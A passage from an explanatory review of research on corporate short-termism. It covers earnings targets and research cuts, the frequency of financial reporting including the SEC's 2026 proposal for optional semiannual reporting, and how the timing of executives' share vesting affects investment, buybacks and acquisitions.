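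Terry concedes the point and uses the gap only as a "detection mechanism", a sign that something unusual happens at the forecast. In his model, more of the stronger companies end up just above the line, which would tend to hide cuts because better prospects normally mean more research. But that sorting comes from the model rather than the data, and the tight-budget explanation would have the opposite effect. Errico and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison.

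Almeida and colleagues get closer to an experiment. They study *accretive* buybacks, in which a company buys enough of its own shares to raise earnings per share by at least a cent. In their example, a company with one billion shares expects to report $2.99 per share when analysts forecast $3.00. It spends $600 million to buy back 10 million shares at $60 each, leaving 990 million. It loses about $5 million in after-tax interest on that cash, so its profit falls from $2.99 billion to about $2.985 billion, but earnings per share rise to just over $3.01. The buyback costs 1% of the company's market value, more than four times the average quarterly buyback.

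Almeida and colleagues sort companies by what they would have reported without the buyback, so a company that used one to raise its earnings per share from $2.99 to $3.01 still counts as about to miss. In data from 1988 to 2010, the chance of an accretive buyback is about 3.5% for companies just below the forecast and under 1.5% for those just above it. Over the following year, companies that had been about to miss cut capital spending by about 10% of its average level, jobs by 5% and research by 3%, relative to companies that had been about to beat the forecast.

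The two groups had similar trends beforehand. The pattern also weakens or disappears where expected. Companies short of money can't afford large buybacks, and the ones just below the line show no significant cuts. The cuts come mainly from the about 35% of companies whose proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, mention earnings per share. A hidden difference between the groups could explain the cuts only if it were absent from the companies that seldom make these buybacks.

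Some sorting remains, because a company that reached $3.00 by cutting research before the quarter ended is already in the comparison group. Almeida and colleagues allow for accounting adjustments and guidance, and exclude the quarter of the buyback from their before-and-after comparison. Their main results hold with these changes. The buybacks are too rare to explain much of the bunching, since only about 4 in 100 companies that are about to miss make one.

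The cuts do not clearly harm shareholders either. Investors reward companies that meet a forecast through a buyback as much as those that meet it any other way, and these companies are later about as profitable, on average, as those that beat the forecast unaided. The buyback companies that cut investment or jobs in the same quarter do worse, with a price reaction 0.23% lower and weaker results afterwards. But they chose to pay for the buyback that way, perhaps because they already lacked better options, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

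Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, in *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used census data and found that companies made cuts at their plants regardless of productivity. If executives were only removing waste, they should have cut the least productive plants first. The researchers link the pattern partly to unions, which may prevent a company from choosing which plants to shrink.

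### From one company to the whole economy

Even a clean comparison of companies just above and just below their earnings targets would not show how targets affect national growth. Both groups face pressure to meet targets, so the comparison misses any effect that pressure has on both. Terry therefore builds a model of the economy in which research leads to new products, which drive growth.

Like the executive with the unprofitable laboratory, his managers want more research than shareholders do. Suppose each dollar of research gives a manager private satisfaction that she values at φ. Her board makes her pay a penalty θ if profit falls short of the forecast, and each extra dollar of research raises the chance of falling short by f. She keeps spending until

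1 − φ + θf = the present value of the profit from the last dollar of research.

Shareholders want her to stop spending on research when the last dollar returns one dollar. With φ at 0.09, close to Terry's estimate, and no penalty for missing the profit target, she keeps spending until the last dollar returns only 91 cents. In this simple version, the board can use the target to correct this fully by setting θf equal to φ. For example, if another $1 million of research raises the chance of a miss by three percentage points, the penalty must matter to her as much as a $3 million loss of company value.

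In the full model, luck moves each year's profit, and managers foresee most of it while analysts don't. A manager who sees that she will just miss the forecast cuts research at the last minute, whatever that research is worth. A heavier penalty for missing the forecast curbs her everyday overspending but causes more of these cuts, so the board has to balance the two. Terry estimates that missing the forecast costs a manager the equivalent of 1.3% of average production profits. This pressure raises her perceived cost of research by 2.4%, about a quarter of the increase needed to cancel her bias toward overspending.

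Terry then removes the penalty from his model. The average company loses about 1.25% of its value, or $189 million, and the median company loses $34 million. Annual growth rises from 2% to 2.047%, and people benefit as much as they would from a 1.1% rise in consumption. Profit targets in the model therefore help shareholders and slightly hurt everyone else, because companies build on one another's research and no inventor captures the full value of a new product.

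The finding that the pressure helps shareholders is close to an assumption. The board in the model picks the penalty that maximises the company's value and can pick none, so the pressure could hardly have come out as harmful. The data determine how large the benefit is. A reader who doubts that managers overspend on research, or that boards choose this pressure deliberately, has little reason to accept that it helps shareholders.

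Across alternative versions of Terry's model, earnings targets reduce growth by 1.8 to 6 basis points and welfare by about 0.4% to 1.5%. The effects are half as large in a version where managers know which projects are good, but much of the cutting still falls on the better projects because they have bigger budgets. Terry also finds that bunching is a poor measure of harm. When managers can predict their profit less exactly, fewer of them land just above the target, but all of them hold back on research as a precaution, and the loss to the economy grows.

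Terry's draft of June 2017 told a rather different story.

| | 2017 draft | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Research growth at companies that just met the forecast | 2.6 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Chief executive's pay after a narrow miss | about 7% lower | about 3.6% lower (with finance chiefs) |
| Source of the pressure | taken as given | chosen by boards |
| Main effect on research | more erratic, average barely changed | lower on average, and more erratic |
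| Company value | may rise, in an extension of the model | about 1% higher |
| Growth per year | almost 0.1 points lower | about 0.05 points lower |
| Welfare | about 0.5% lower | about 1.1% lower |

In the draft, managers cut research in one year and spent heavily on it later, and growth suffered because erratic funding wastes money. The main version had no overspending managers, so the pressure could not help by curbing overspending. Between the two versions, the estimated loss of growth halved while the estimated loss of welfare doubled. Nick Bunker commented on an early draft in 2016, in Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic growth*. He found the evidence from companies quite convincing but thought the model might not convince everyone, and the revisions suggest that his caution was sensible.

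### Raising prices to reach the target

Besides cutting research, a company can add a cent to its quarterly earnings per share by raising prices or ending a discount. Profit rises at once because many customers don't switch straight away. The loss comes later, as customers leave and fewer new ones arrive.

Errico and colleagues look for this in the *markup*, the ratio of a company's price to the cost of producing one more unit. Markups grew 1.36 percentage points more at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed, though a 2023 draft put the gap at 0.8 points. The researchers also classified what chief executives said about customers on calls with investors. Over the following two years, the tone of these comments worsened by almost 10% more at companies that had just met the forecast. The data don't show whether the markup gap came from higher list prices, smaller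 discounts or a shift towards more profitable products, and the researchers acknowledge that accounting adjustments might explain part of it. The customer result rests on only 1,770 observations.

Their model resembles Terry's, with managers who keep prices too low because they want more customers. Pressure to meet the forecast corrects this. The average company raises its markup by 0.2 percentage points and its yearly profit by 1.2%, or about $5 million. Consumers pay 0.087% more, but households also own the companies, and the extra profit more than makes up for the higher prices, so consumption rises by 0.07% a year.

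Profit targets benefit the public in this model, whereas they harm it in Terry's. The gain depends on every household owning a share of the profits, so a family with no shares would only pay the higher prices. The gain also shrinks where customers switch easily, because companies there raise prices more aggressively and earn less from doing so, and consumers may then lose overall. Neither model includes the other's mechanism, so nobody can simply add the two results.

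## How often companies must report

Every quarterly report gives investors another chance to compare profit with a forecast, so a regulator who wants executives to look further ahead could require fewer reports. But shareholders also rely on reports to catch bad decisions, and an executive who reports only twice a year can hide one for longer. The effect of measuring an agent more often therefore depends on whether it does more to encourage short-term thinking or to discourage bad decisions.

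### A model with both effects

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short‐Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2014) models two effects of more frequent reporting together. Share prices become better at deterring projects that lose money, but managers become more likely to pass over good projects that pay off late.

In the 2012 draft, *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism*, the manager's only aim is the best average payoff for the current shareholders, some of whom will end up selling early. She can invest in a slow project, a quick one, or neither. The slow project is worth more in total whatever happens, while the quick one brings in more money at the start. Both cost the same, so investors can't tell from the spending which one she picked.

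In a simplified version with invented figures, each project costs $10 million and business conditions have a 70% chance of being good.

| | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| Value in good conditions | $16 million | $14 million |
| Value in bad conditions | $4 million | $3 million |
| Average value | $12.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Chance of a strong first report in good conditions | 60% | 95% |
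| Chance of a strong first report in bad conditions | 10% | 30% |

Suppose the company has to report before the early sellers leave, and investors expect the slow project. They will value the company at $15.2 million after a strong report and $10.1 million after a weak one. The quick project produces a strong report far more often, so if the manager secretly switches to it, early sellers get $13.95 million on average instead of $12.4 million. But shareholders who stay until the project's real value is clear lose $1.7 million. If 60% of shareholders sell early, the switch raises the average payoff across all shareholders, so the manager makes it.

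Investors can work this out too, so they come to expect the quick project, and everyone, including early sellers, ends up with $10.7 million on average. Going back to the slow project would not help, because it would usually produce a weak first report, and early sellers would then get only about $8.2 million. If the first report comes after the early sellers have gone, the price they get can't depend on her choice, so she picks the slow project.

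Early reports discipline a manager who has a poor idea. Suppose she privately knows that the chance of good conditions is only 40%. Even the slow project is then worth $8.8 million, less than it costs. Such ideas are rare, so investors who see her invest still assume the chance is 70%. Without an early report, shareholders who sell early get $12.4 million for something worth $8.8 million. If 40% of shareholders sell early, their gain outweighs the loss to the rest, and she funds the bad project at the expense of whoever buys the shares. With an early report, which will probably be weak, early sellers get about $11.6 million. That gain is too small to outweigh the loss to the rest, so she drops the idea.

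When 40% of shareholders sell early, then, frequent reports are an improvement, because they stop the bad ideas and she still chooses the slow project for her good ones. At 60%, the reports still stop the bad ideas, but they cost $1.7 million on every good one. Whether frequent reports are better depends on how many shareholders sell early and how often managers are tempted by bad projects, and neither is easy to measure.

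The problem arises only if shareholders are impatient and, as in Stein's models, investors know less than the manager. If investors could see which project the manager had chosen, they would pay $12.4 million for the slow one from the start, however soon they planned to sell.

Laboratory experiments give the model mixed support. Gigler and colleagues cite one by Bhojraj and Libby, who asked experienced financial managers from listed companies to make decisions under different reporting rules. The managers became short-sighted when they faced both strong pressure from share prices and frequent reports. In a later experiment, *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, frequent reports modestly increased short-termism, as the model predicts, but did not produce the predicted reduction in overinvestment. Letting participants announce non-binding investment plans reduced overinvestment, but only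 when reports were infrequent.

### American companies between 1950 and 1970

Every listed American company now has to report quarterly, so researchers have no half-yearly reporters to compare them with. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) therefore studies an earlier period, when companies reported at different frequencies. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had asked its companies to report quarterly as early as 1929, and about 90% of its active domestic companies were doing so before the SEC's 1955 change. The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges only began in 1962 to require quarterly reports from new companies and to press existing ones to provide them.

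Companies therefore moved to more frequent reports in different years. Kraft and colleagues compared the change in investment at companies that had just moved with the change over the same period at companies whose frequency stayed the same. Spending on fixed assets, such as factories and machinery, fell by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the comparison group. For a company with $500 million of assets, that is $7.5 million to $9.5 million a year. The fall lasted at least five years. (Problems with the data kept research spending out of the study.)

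The fall in investment fits short-termism much better than it fits the idea that the reports stopped managers from wasting money. If managers had only cut waste, the companies should have produced as much as before with fewer assets, but sales growth, sales per dollar of assets and return on assets all declined. The fall was also concentrated in industries where capital spending takes longer to raise profit. Spending that pays back sooner, such as on inventory or credit to customers, did not drop.

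A third possibility is that the companies' prospects happened to worsen at about the time they switched, which would have lowered investment, sales growth and productivity whatever the reporting rules. Kraft and colleagues reply that regulators and exchanges imposed the timing, and that the two groups' investment had moved in parallel beforehand. Allowing for events in particular states or industries also made little difference to the results. These are good replies, though the timing was less clearly outside a company's control where an exchange only pressed it to change.

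The study also covers executives who worked more than half a century ago. Theory predicts a bigger effect where executives hold more share-based pay or fear a takeover, but there are too few records to test that. The study can't show whether reporting less often would reverse the fall. Analysts and investors have since organized their work around quarterly reports, and some of the pressure may remain after a reporting rule is removed.

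### Britain and the European Union

European lawmakers rejected compulsory quarterly accounts in 2004, partly because they feared short-termism. Instead, they required companies to publish a written statement about the first and third quarters, without accounts. Britain introduced this requirement in 2007 and dropped it in 2014, after the European Union decided it was no longer necessary.

Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal studied both British changes and, according to Kraft and colleagues, found no fall in investment when the statements became compulsory. Among the British companies that had to start issuing them, 94% gave only a description in words, with no quarterly sales or profit figures. The American companies in the earlier study had to publish full accounts. This is probably the main reason the British and American results differ. In the theory, a manager is penalised because investors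 read too much into an early profit figure, and most of these British companies never published one.

Ernstberger, Link and Vogler compared companies across the European Union, where fewer than half the countries had made quarterly reporting compulsory. As Gigler and colleagues describe the results, companies that reported quarterly did more real earnings management than those that reported half-yearly. The difference was largest where shareholders had short horizons and few analysts followed the company. But a company can push sales into March and reverse the effect by June without cancelling a factory it planned to build. Kraft and colleagues also distinguish between shifting sales and cutting investment, which means both European findings can be true. Quarterly statements may have encouraged companies to manage earnings around particular targets without changing how much they invested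 overall.

After Britain dropped the requirement to report quarterly, barely 10% of its listed companies stopped doing so, according to a 2017 CFA Institute paper cited by AJ Bell Investcentre, a British investment platform. Trading updates between half-yearly results are still common, although some are only a line long.

Companies want people to know about a good quarter, so investors may treat silence as a sign of a bad one. This gives even executives who complain about quarterly reports a reason to keep publishing them. Kraft and colleagues describe a theory in which managers would like to disclose less to escape short-term pressure, but can't credibly commit to it. They therefore publish more, and invest too little in the long term, even when no law requires the reports. Some well-regarded companies have stopped anyway. Paul Polman ended quarterly reports at the consumer goods company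 Unilever in 2009 and later said that its people no longer argued about delaying a product launch to suit the quarter. He was judging his own decision, so this is weak evidence that stopping helped.

The British experience is mainly useful as evidence of what happens when a government makes quarterly reports optional, as the SEC now proposes to do. Because so few companies stopped reporting quarterly, it provides little evidence of how half-yearly reporting would affect a company that adopted it.

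### The SEC's proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let a company replace its three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, while still filing an annual report. Cohen and colleagues explain that a company would choose by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report and could not switch until the next one. A company that left the box blank would keep reporting quarterly. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as the old one, including accounts reviewed by an auditor, and would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends.

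SEC chairman Paul Atkins has mostly argued for the change on grounds of cost and choice. In the press release *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, he said that rigid rules had kept companies and their investors from deciding for themselves how often to report. He also wants more companies to go public and stay public. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, according to figures from Atkins that A&O Shearman repeats. The argument about short-termism comes more from President Trump, who said in September 2025 that half-yearly reports would help executives run companies for the long term.

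According to Mondaq's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC's own document cites evidence from Britain and Singapore that reporting less often has little effect on investment. This may reassure people who fear that companies would invest less, but it also gives little support to the claim that they would invest more.

The money directly at stake is modest. MFA (2026) reports estimated benefits of about $394 million a year and costs of $159 million. Even if exchange-listed companies received all the benefits, each would get an average of about $84,000 a year. A research project worth $5 million to shareholders, like the one in the first example, would outweigh a year's savings at more than fifty such companies. If the change lengthened horizons even slightly, the effect would matter far more than the paperwork, as would a small rise in the return that investors demand for holding shares they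 know less about.

Some of the savings may not appear, because companies need quarterly figures for their own boards and lenders often require them. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that choose half-yearly filing to keep publishing quarterly results, at least at first, with smaller companies more likely to stop altogether. Lawyers at an October conference warned that a company might have to put more into its quarterly press releases if it no longer filed a 10-Q (The Legal 500, *What Public Companies Need To Know*, 2026).

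The quarterly press release announces the profit that investors compare with the forecast. The 10-Q adds a standardised record, reviewed by an auditor, that lets people compare companies (Rice Business, 2026). A company that dropped the 10-Q and kept the press release would therefore lose the more reliable document, and its managers would still face the same target every three months.

### The letters

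The SEC asked for public comments on the new proposal and received more than it could quickly post. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who tracks the letters, had found more than 170,000 original ones by 8 August 2026, 99.5% of them against the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The total later passed 200,000, the most the SEC has ever received, Globes reports. When the SEC asked a more general question about reporting frequency in 2018, it received 89 letters, according to Zach (2026), *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker (S7-26-18)*.

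Individual investors wrote most of the letters opposing the proposal, and many letters follow a template without discussing its details. These letters show that the public dislikes the idea, but they are poor evidence about its effects. The main concern in the more detailed letters is investors' access to information. Insiders would know things for longer before other investors did, and small investors, who have no access to executives, would suffer most. Auditors would do one interim review a year instead of three and might find errors later. Investors also use one company's results to judge its competitors and suppliers, so they could know less even about companies that kept reporting quarterly.

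Professional bodies have mostly been critical too, though they disagree about the alternative. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group, called the potential benefits unclear. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents funds, wants to keep compulsory quarterly accounts but would accept a shorter form. A group that comments on the regulator's work repeated its preference for the current system in *Shadow SEC Statement No. 8* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), although it had earlier called an optional rule the second-best choice. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, quotes a British study's conclusion that half-yearly reporting is "not an effective remedy" for short-termism, and blames executive pay and activist hedge funds instead.

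Since 2017 Israel has let small listed companies report half-yearly, and Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University studied the results. According to Globes, the SEC cites her finding that audit costs fell, while the SEC's critics cite her finding that the companies became less transparent. Both findings could be true, but neither shows whether managers planned further ahead.

Criticism continued after the comment period. On 24 November 2026, four Wharton professors, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert, argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms. The evidence on investment supports them at least in part. The best study favouring less frequent reports covers a period before modern analysts, and more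 recent evidence shows little effect from reporting frequency.

The SEC had not adopted the rule by early December 2026. A&O Shearman expected the SEC to finalize several of its proposals early in 2027 but doubted that all of them would outlast the current administration. A company that changed its reporting in 2027 might have to change back a few years later.

### Ending guidance instead

Many critics of the proposal say that the SEC should focus on quarterly guidance instead of quarterly reports. The law requires quarterly reports, which describe past results, but guidance is voluntary. The proposal would not restrict guidance, so a company could file accounts twice a year and still announce a profit target for every quarter. Poole College of Management's *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?*, which argues for making quarterly reports optional, notes that companies could continue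 to issue both reports and guidance.

EIN Presswire's *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* quotes Marcie Frost, who runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. She argues that if the SEC wants longer horizons, it should discourage companies from issuing quarterly forecasts and leave their accounts as they are. This would remove a target that executives set for themselves, while investors would keep the information they use to hold executives to account. When Google listed its shares in 2004, it declined to give quarterly guidance, saying that it did not want to lose sight of its long-term goals.

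James Park, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, would instead require companies to publish a projection every quarter along with the assumptions behind it, according to *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). Investors who understood the assumptions would react less when a company missed its projection, so managers would have less reason to avoid a miss. That might work when the cause was an unexpected rise in the price of steel, but it would help less when the company had spent more on research, because investors would still have to judge whether the research was any good.

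The evidence on companies that stopped giving guidance weighs against Frost's side. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found that companies usually stopped after poor results. They did not then invest more than companies that kept giving guidance, and analysts' forecasts for them became less accurate. Companies in trouble may be unable to invest more, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit for healthy ones.

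Executives also still have targets to meet after their company stops giving guidance. Analysts continue to publish forecasts, which may be harder to meet without the company's help, and executives would still have last year's profit to beat.

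## Executive pay and the date shares vest

When a company stops giving guidance, its executives still have their own shares to sell. Profit targets matter to an executive largely because they affect the price at which she will sell. The pressure on her therefore depends on how much she expects to sell soon, which depends largely on when her shares vest.

### Size and horizon

The chief executive in the opening example stood to lose $400,000 from a temporary fall in the share price because she planned to sell her whole holding just after the results. If she had planned to sell only a tenth of the same holding then and the rest over ten years, the fall would have cost her $40,000.

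Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, the published version of their 2013 paper, measure her concern for today's price by the shares and options due to vest in a given quarter. In the models behind their test, Edmans and colleagues explain, her short-term incentive is

shares held × fraction she expects to sell this quarter × share price.

The usual measure of share pay leaves out when the shares vest, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. Three found that executives with larger holdings did more earnings management, while a fourth found no link between holdings and accounting fraud.

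### Pay duration

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, put a number on the horizon of a whole pay package. They borrowed the idea from bonds, whose "duration" is the average wait for the money, weighted by how much arrives at each date. For pay, the formula is

duration = (Σ Rᵢtᵢ + Σ Oⱼtⱼ) / (S + B + Σ Rᵢ + Σ Oⱼ).

S is the year's salary and B the bonus, both treated as paid immediately. Each R is the value of a share grant, each O the value of an option grant, and each t the number of years until that grant vests. If a grant vests in equal yearly parts, (t + 1)/2 replaces t because it is the average wait, which is two years for a grant that vests over three years.

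The two invented packages below are each worth $5 million and contain the same amount of share pay.

| Part of pay | Value, $ million | Average wait, package A | Average wait, package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Options | 1.5 | 2 years (equal parts over three years) | 3 years (equal parts over five years) |
| Shares | 2.0 | 2 years (all at once) | 5 years (all at once) |
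| Pay duration | | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The sum is (1.5 × 2 + 2 × 2)/5 = 1.4 for package A and (1.5 × 3 + 2 × 5)/5 = 2.9 for package B. A measure based on the value of share pay would be the same for both packages.

Package A is close to normal. Between 2006 and 2009, pay duration at large and medium-sized American companies averaged 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all the executives whose pay they disclosed. Gopalan says in Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure* that these companies' projects typically last five to ten years.

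In their 2012 working paper *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues found that companies with shorter pay durations had more abnormal *accruals*, the accounting entries that move profit between years without moving cash. The link appeared only for accruals that raised profit, and it was stronger at small and young companies, where outsiders find it harder to check the accounts. Moving profit between years need not cost the company anything, so the finding is better evidence that executives had a motive to raise short-term profit than that their companies lost money.

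The basic duration formula also averages only the grants that a board makes in one year, so it ignores older shares. An executive who receives package B may have $3 million of older shares vesting next month. Gopalan and colleagues also calculated a version that includes older grants, and it was shorter. Boards choose each year's grants with the company's current prospects in mind, so those prospects could affect both the pay and the behaviour.

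### Shares that come due this quarter

Edmans and colleagues reduce this problem by counting the equity that vests in a quarter, most of which boards granted years before. Executives have several reasons to sell when shares vest. Vesting usually triggers a tax bill, and an executive with most of her wealth in one company will want to spread the risk. Many boards also require executives to own a minimum number of vested shares, so they can sell old shares only when new ones vest.

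The study uses 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives between 2006 and 2010. On average, $785,000 of shares and options vested in a quarter, although nothing vested in 62% of quarters. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more in shares, a 16% increase over their average sales.

Edmans and colleagues found that investment grew more slowly in those quarters. Growth in research and net capital spending fell by the equivalent of 0.2% of a company's assets over a year, or 11% of the average rate of investment, which is about $1.8 million a year at the median company. All five of their measures of research and capital spending showed a decline. The result also held when they counted only shares that vest with time. This check matters because some shares vest when profit reaches a threshold, and an executive could reach it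 by cutting research, in which case the cut would cause the vesting.

Companies also issued more positive earnings guidance in quarters when more shares vested, but their negative guidance did not increase. Analysts raised their forecasts during the same quarters, and companies became more likely to beat those forecasts narrowly, but not more likely to beat them by a wide margin. One would expect this pattern if executives cut spending, told investors that profit was improving and then sold their shares.

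Share prices rose by 2.5% on average after positive guidance. Chief executives made 67% of their sales for the quarter within 20 trading days of that guidance, compared with about 43% if they had spread their sales evenly. Some of this clustering is automatic, since most companies let executives trade only at certain times, commonly just after results, and 80% of guidance comes out with results.

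The average chief executive sold $958,000 of shares in that window, so a 2.5% rise was worth only about $24,000 to her. Edmans and colleagues reply that people have broken the law for similar sums, citing a median gain of about $35,000 in 2008 dollars from illegal insider trading in the 1980s. Guidance is also only one way to raise a share price. Even so, few executives would do something obviously harmful for a gain of this size, which is consistent with the modest size of the cuts.

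### When hundreds of companies removed vesting periods

A change in American accounting rules provides a cleaner test. In December 2004 the Financial Accounting Standards Board adopted FAS 123-R, which made companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from profit, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, identified 723 companies that did so. The early vesting cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%, the largest shortening of horizons at these companies in ten years.

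*Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* explains that the companies chose to do this, so they may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected investment. Ladika and Sautner therefore use the timing of the rule, which applied from the first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended in December had until the end of 2005 to remove vesting periods, while one whose year ended in March had until March 2006. Most companies had fixed their year-ends long before anyone thought of the rule, so the deadline was close to random.

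Companies with the earlier deadline were much more likely to remove vesting periods in 2005, and more likely to cut investment that year. The median company that removed them cut research and capital spending by a total of $14 million. Afterwards, the companies reported higher profits and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

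An earlier draft, *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2014), gave less dramatic figures for investment. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early led the median company to cut capital spending by about $3 million relative to its industry, and the fall in research spending was not statistically significant. The draft and final figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not simply a correction, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

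The draft also reports that the same comparison of year-ends found no difference in investment in the years before the rule, so any other cause of the result would have to affect the June-to-December companies in 2005 alone. The cuts occurred only in industries with little competition and were concentrated at companies that few analysts followed. The method does not measure the effect on companies that would never have removed vesting periods, as Ladika and Sautner acknowledge.

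Early vesting also led more chief executives to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) examines 767 companies that removed vesting periods, which let departing chief executives keep an extra $1.5 million of equity. Their rate of voluntary departure rose from 6% to 19%. Some of the chief executives who cut investment may therefore have been planning to leave as well as to sell shares, and the two motives are hard to separate in the study of investment.

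### News in vesting months

An executive can also raise the share price by choosing when to publish good news, which harms the company far less than cancelling research. According to a summary in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019), *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives move news into the months when their shares vest and away from the months just before and after. Investors reacted to these optional announcements without taking the vesting into account.

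If the news would have come out anyway, timing its release does not change what the company is worth in the end. The executive gains at the expense of whoever buys her shares, but shareholders as a whole lose little, so this is not short-termism in the strict sense. The timing is still evidence of motive, because a wish to run the company efficiently might explain a cut to wasteful research but not why announcements cluster around the date when the chief executive can sell.

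### Were the cuts good for shareholders?

The strongest objection to these studies is that the cuts may have been efficient. If managers tend to spend too much, as Terry assumes, an executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to cut wasteful spending, which benefits shareholders.

Edmans and colleagues could see how much companies invested but not whether the projects were any good, so their tests are indirect. Production and operating costs did not fall relative to sales, although an executive who was cutting waste would probably have cut it there too. Some of the lost investment also came back over the next three quarters, which suggests that executives were postponing good projects rather than cancelling bad ones. But delaying the research project in the opening example by a year would cost shareholders only about $0.4 million, compared with $5 million for cancelling it.

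The cuts were larger at companies where big investors held fewer of the shares. Edmans and colleagues take this as a sign of short-termism, because big investors have more reason to look beyond a quarter's profit. But companies without watchful owners may also have more waste to cut, so the result fits both short-termism and the removal of waste.

Edmans, Fang and Huang looked instead at buybacks and acquisitions, because later share returns are a better guide to whether those were good decisions. Between 2006 and 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given quarter by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 37.5%, and the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.6 points, from an average of 15.8%. Returns relative to the whole market followed the same pattern in both cases.

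| Difference in return when vesting equity is one standard deviation higher | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event, annualised | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | not significant | −0.73% |
| Fourth year | not significant | −0.62% |

For a $1 billion company, the buyback figures amount to a gain of about $3 million when the chief executive is selling and a loss of about $19 million over the next two years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vesting makes executives more careful with shareholders' money.

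Acquisitions are better evidence of harm to shareholders than buybacks are. When a company pays $50 for its own shares and they are worth $45, the investors who sell gain $5 a share at the expense of those who stay. Shareholders as a group lose only if the company would otherwise have spent the cash on something valuable. When a company overpays for another business, the excess goes to that business's owners. Edmans, Fang and Huang also found that companies with more vesting equity later wrote off more of what they had paid for acquisitions. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with write-offs four years later that were higher by 0.93% of the deal's price, compared with an average of 16.76%.

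An acquisition can pay off for insiders who sell their shares early, as it did at Bazaarvoice, a company that sells software for customer reviews. In June 2012 Bazaarvoice bought PowerReviews, its closest competitor, and Bazaarvoice's share price climbed above $20. Its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares before the Department of Justice sued on competition grounds in January 2013. Bazaarvoice had to give up PowerReviews, and its shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal would eliminate their main competitor, so they probably knew that a lawsuit was likely. The case does not show that vesting dates prompted the acquisition.

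Chief executives sold about twice as much stock in the two days after a buyback announcement as in the two days before. Edmans, Fang and Huang argue that an executive who thought the shares were cheap would not sell her own while the company was buying. Their argument is weaker because executives also sell to pay taxes or to diversify, and because rules restrict when they may trade.

None of this shows that the cancelled research was worth funding. The link between vesting and buybacks barely changed when the researchers controlled for investment, so the buybacks were not just a way to spend the savings. The results make the efficiency explanation less plausible because they show poor decisions at the same times. Edmans, Fang and Huang call the results "suggestive evidence" of harm. Almeida and colleagues, who studied buybacks aimed at meeting a profit target, found no clear loss to shareholders.

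Stock returns after FAS 123-R are probably weak evidence of harm from cutting investment. In their 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner report that companies that removed vesting periods trailed the stock market by about 14% over the next two years, after adjusting for risk. But an investment cut of a few million dollars could hardly explain so large a shortfall, and these companies had chosen to remove the vesting periods, so many of them probably had other problems.

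The returns also differ from what Stein's model predicts. In the model, investors expect the manager to try to boost the price and allow for it, so she cannot fool them. But here prices rose and then fell. Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest that investors overlook vesting dates, which are hard to piece together from company filings. If so, executives have more to gain from boosting the price than the model implies.

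### Did boards plan it?

The link between vesting and lower investment could also arise if boards scheduled shares to vest when they expected the company to invest less. Boards do seem to match pay to the business. Gopalan and colleagues found longer pay durations at companies with more growth opportunities, long-lived assets and research.

Edmans and colleagues compare each company with itself in other quarters, so differences between companies are not a serious problem. The link held when they counted only grants made at least two years earlier, when a board could hardly have foreseen a weak quarter. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts during the quarter, which would be odd if the drop in spending had been predictable for years.

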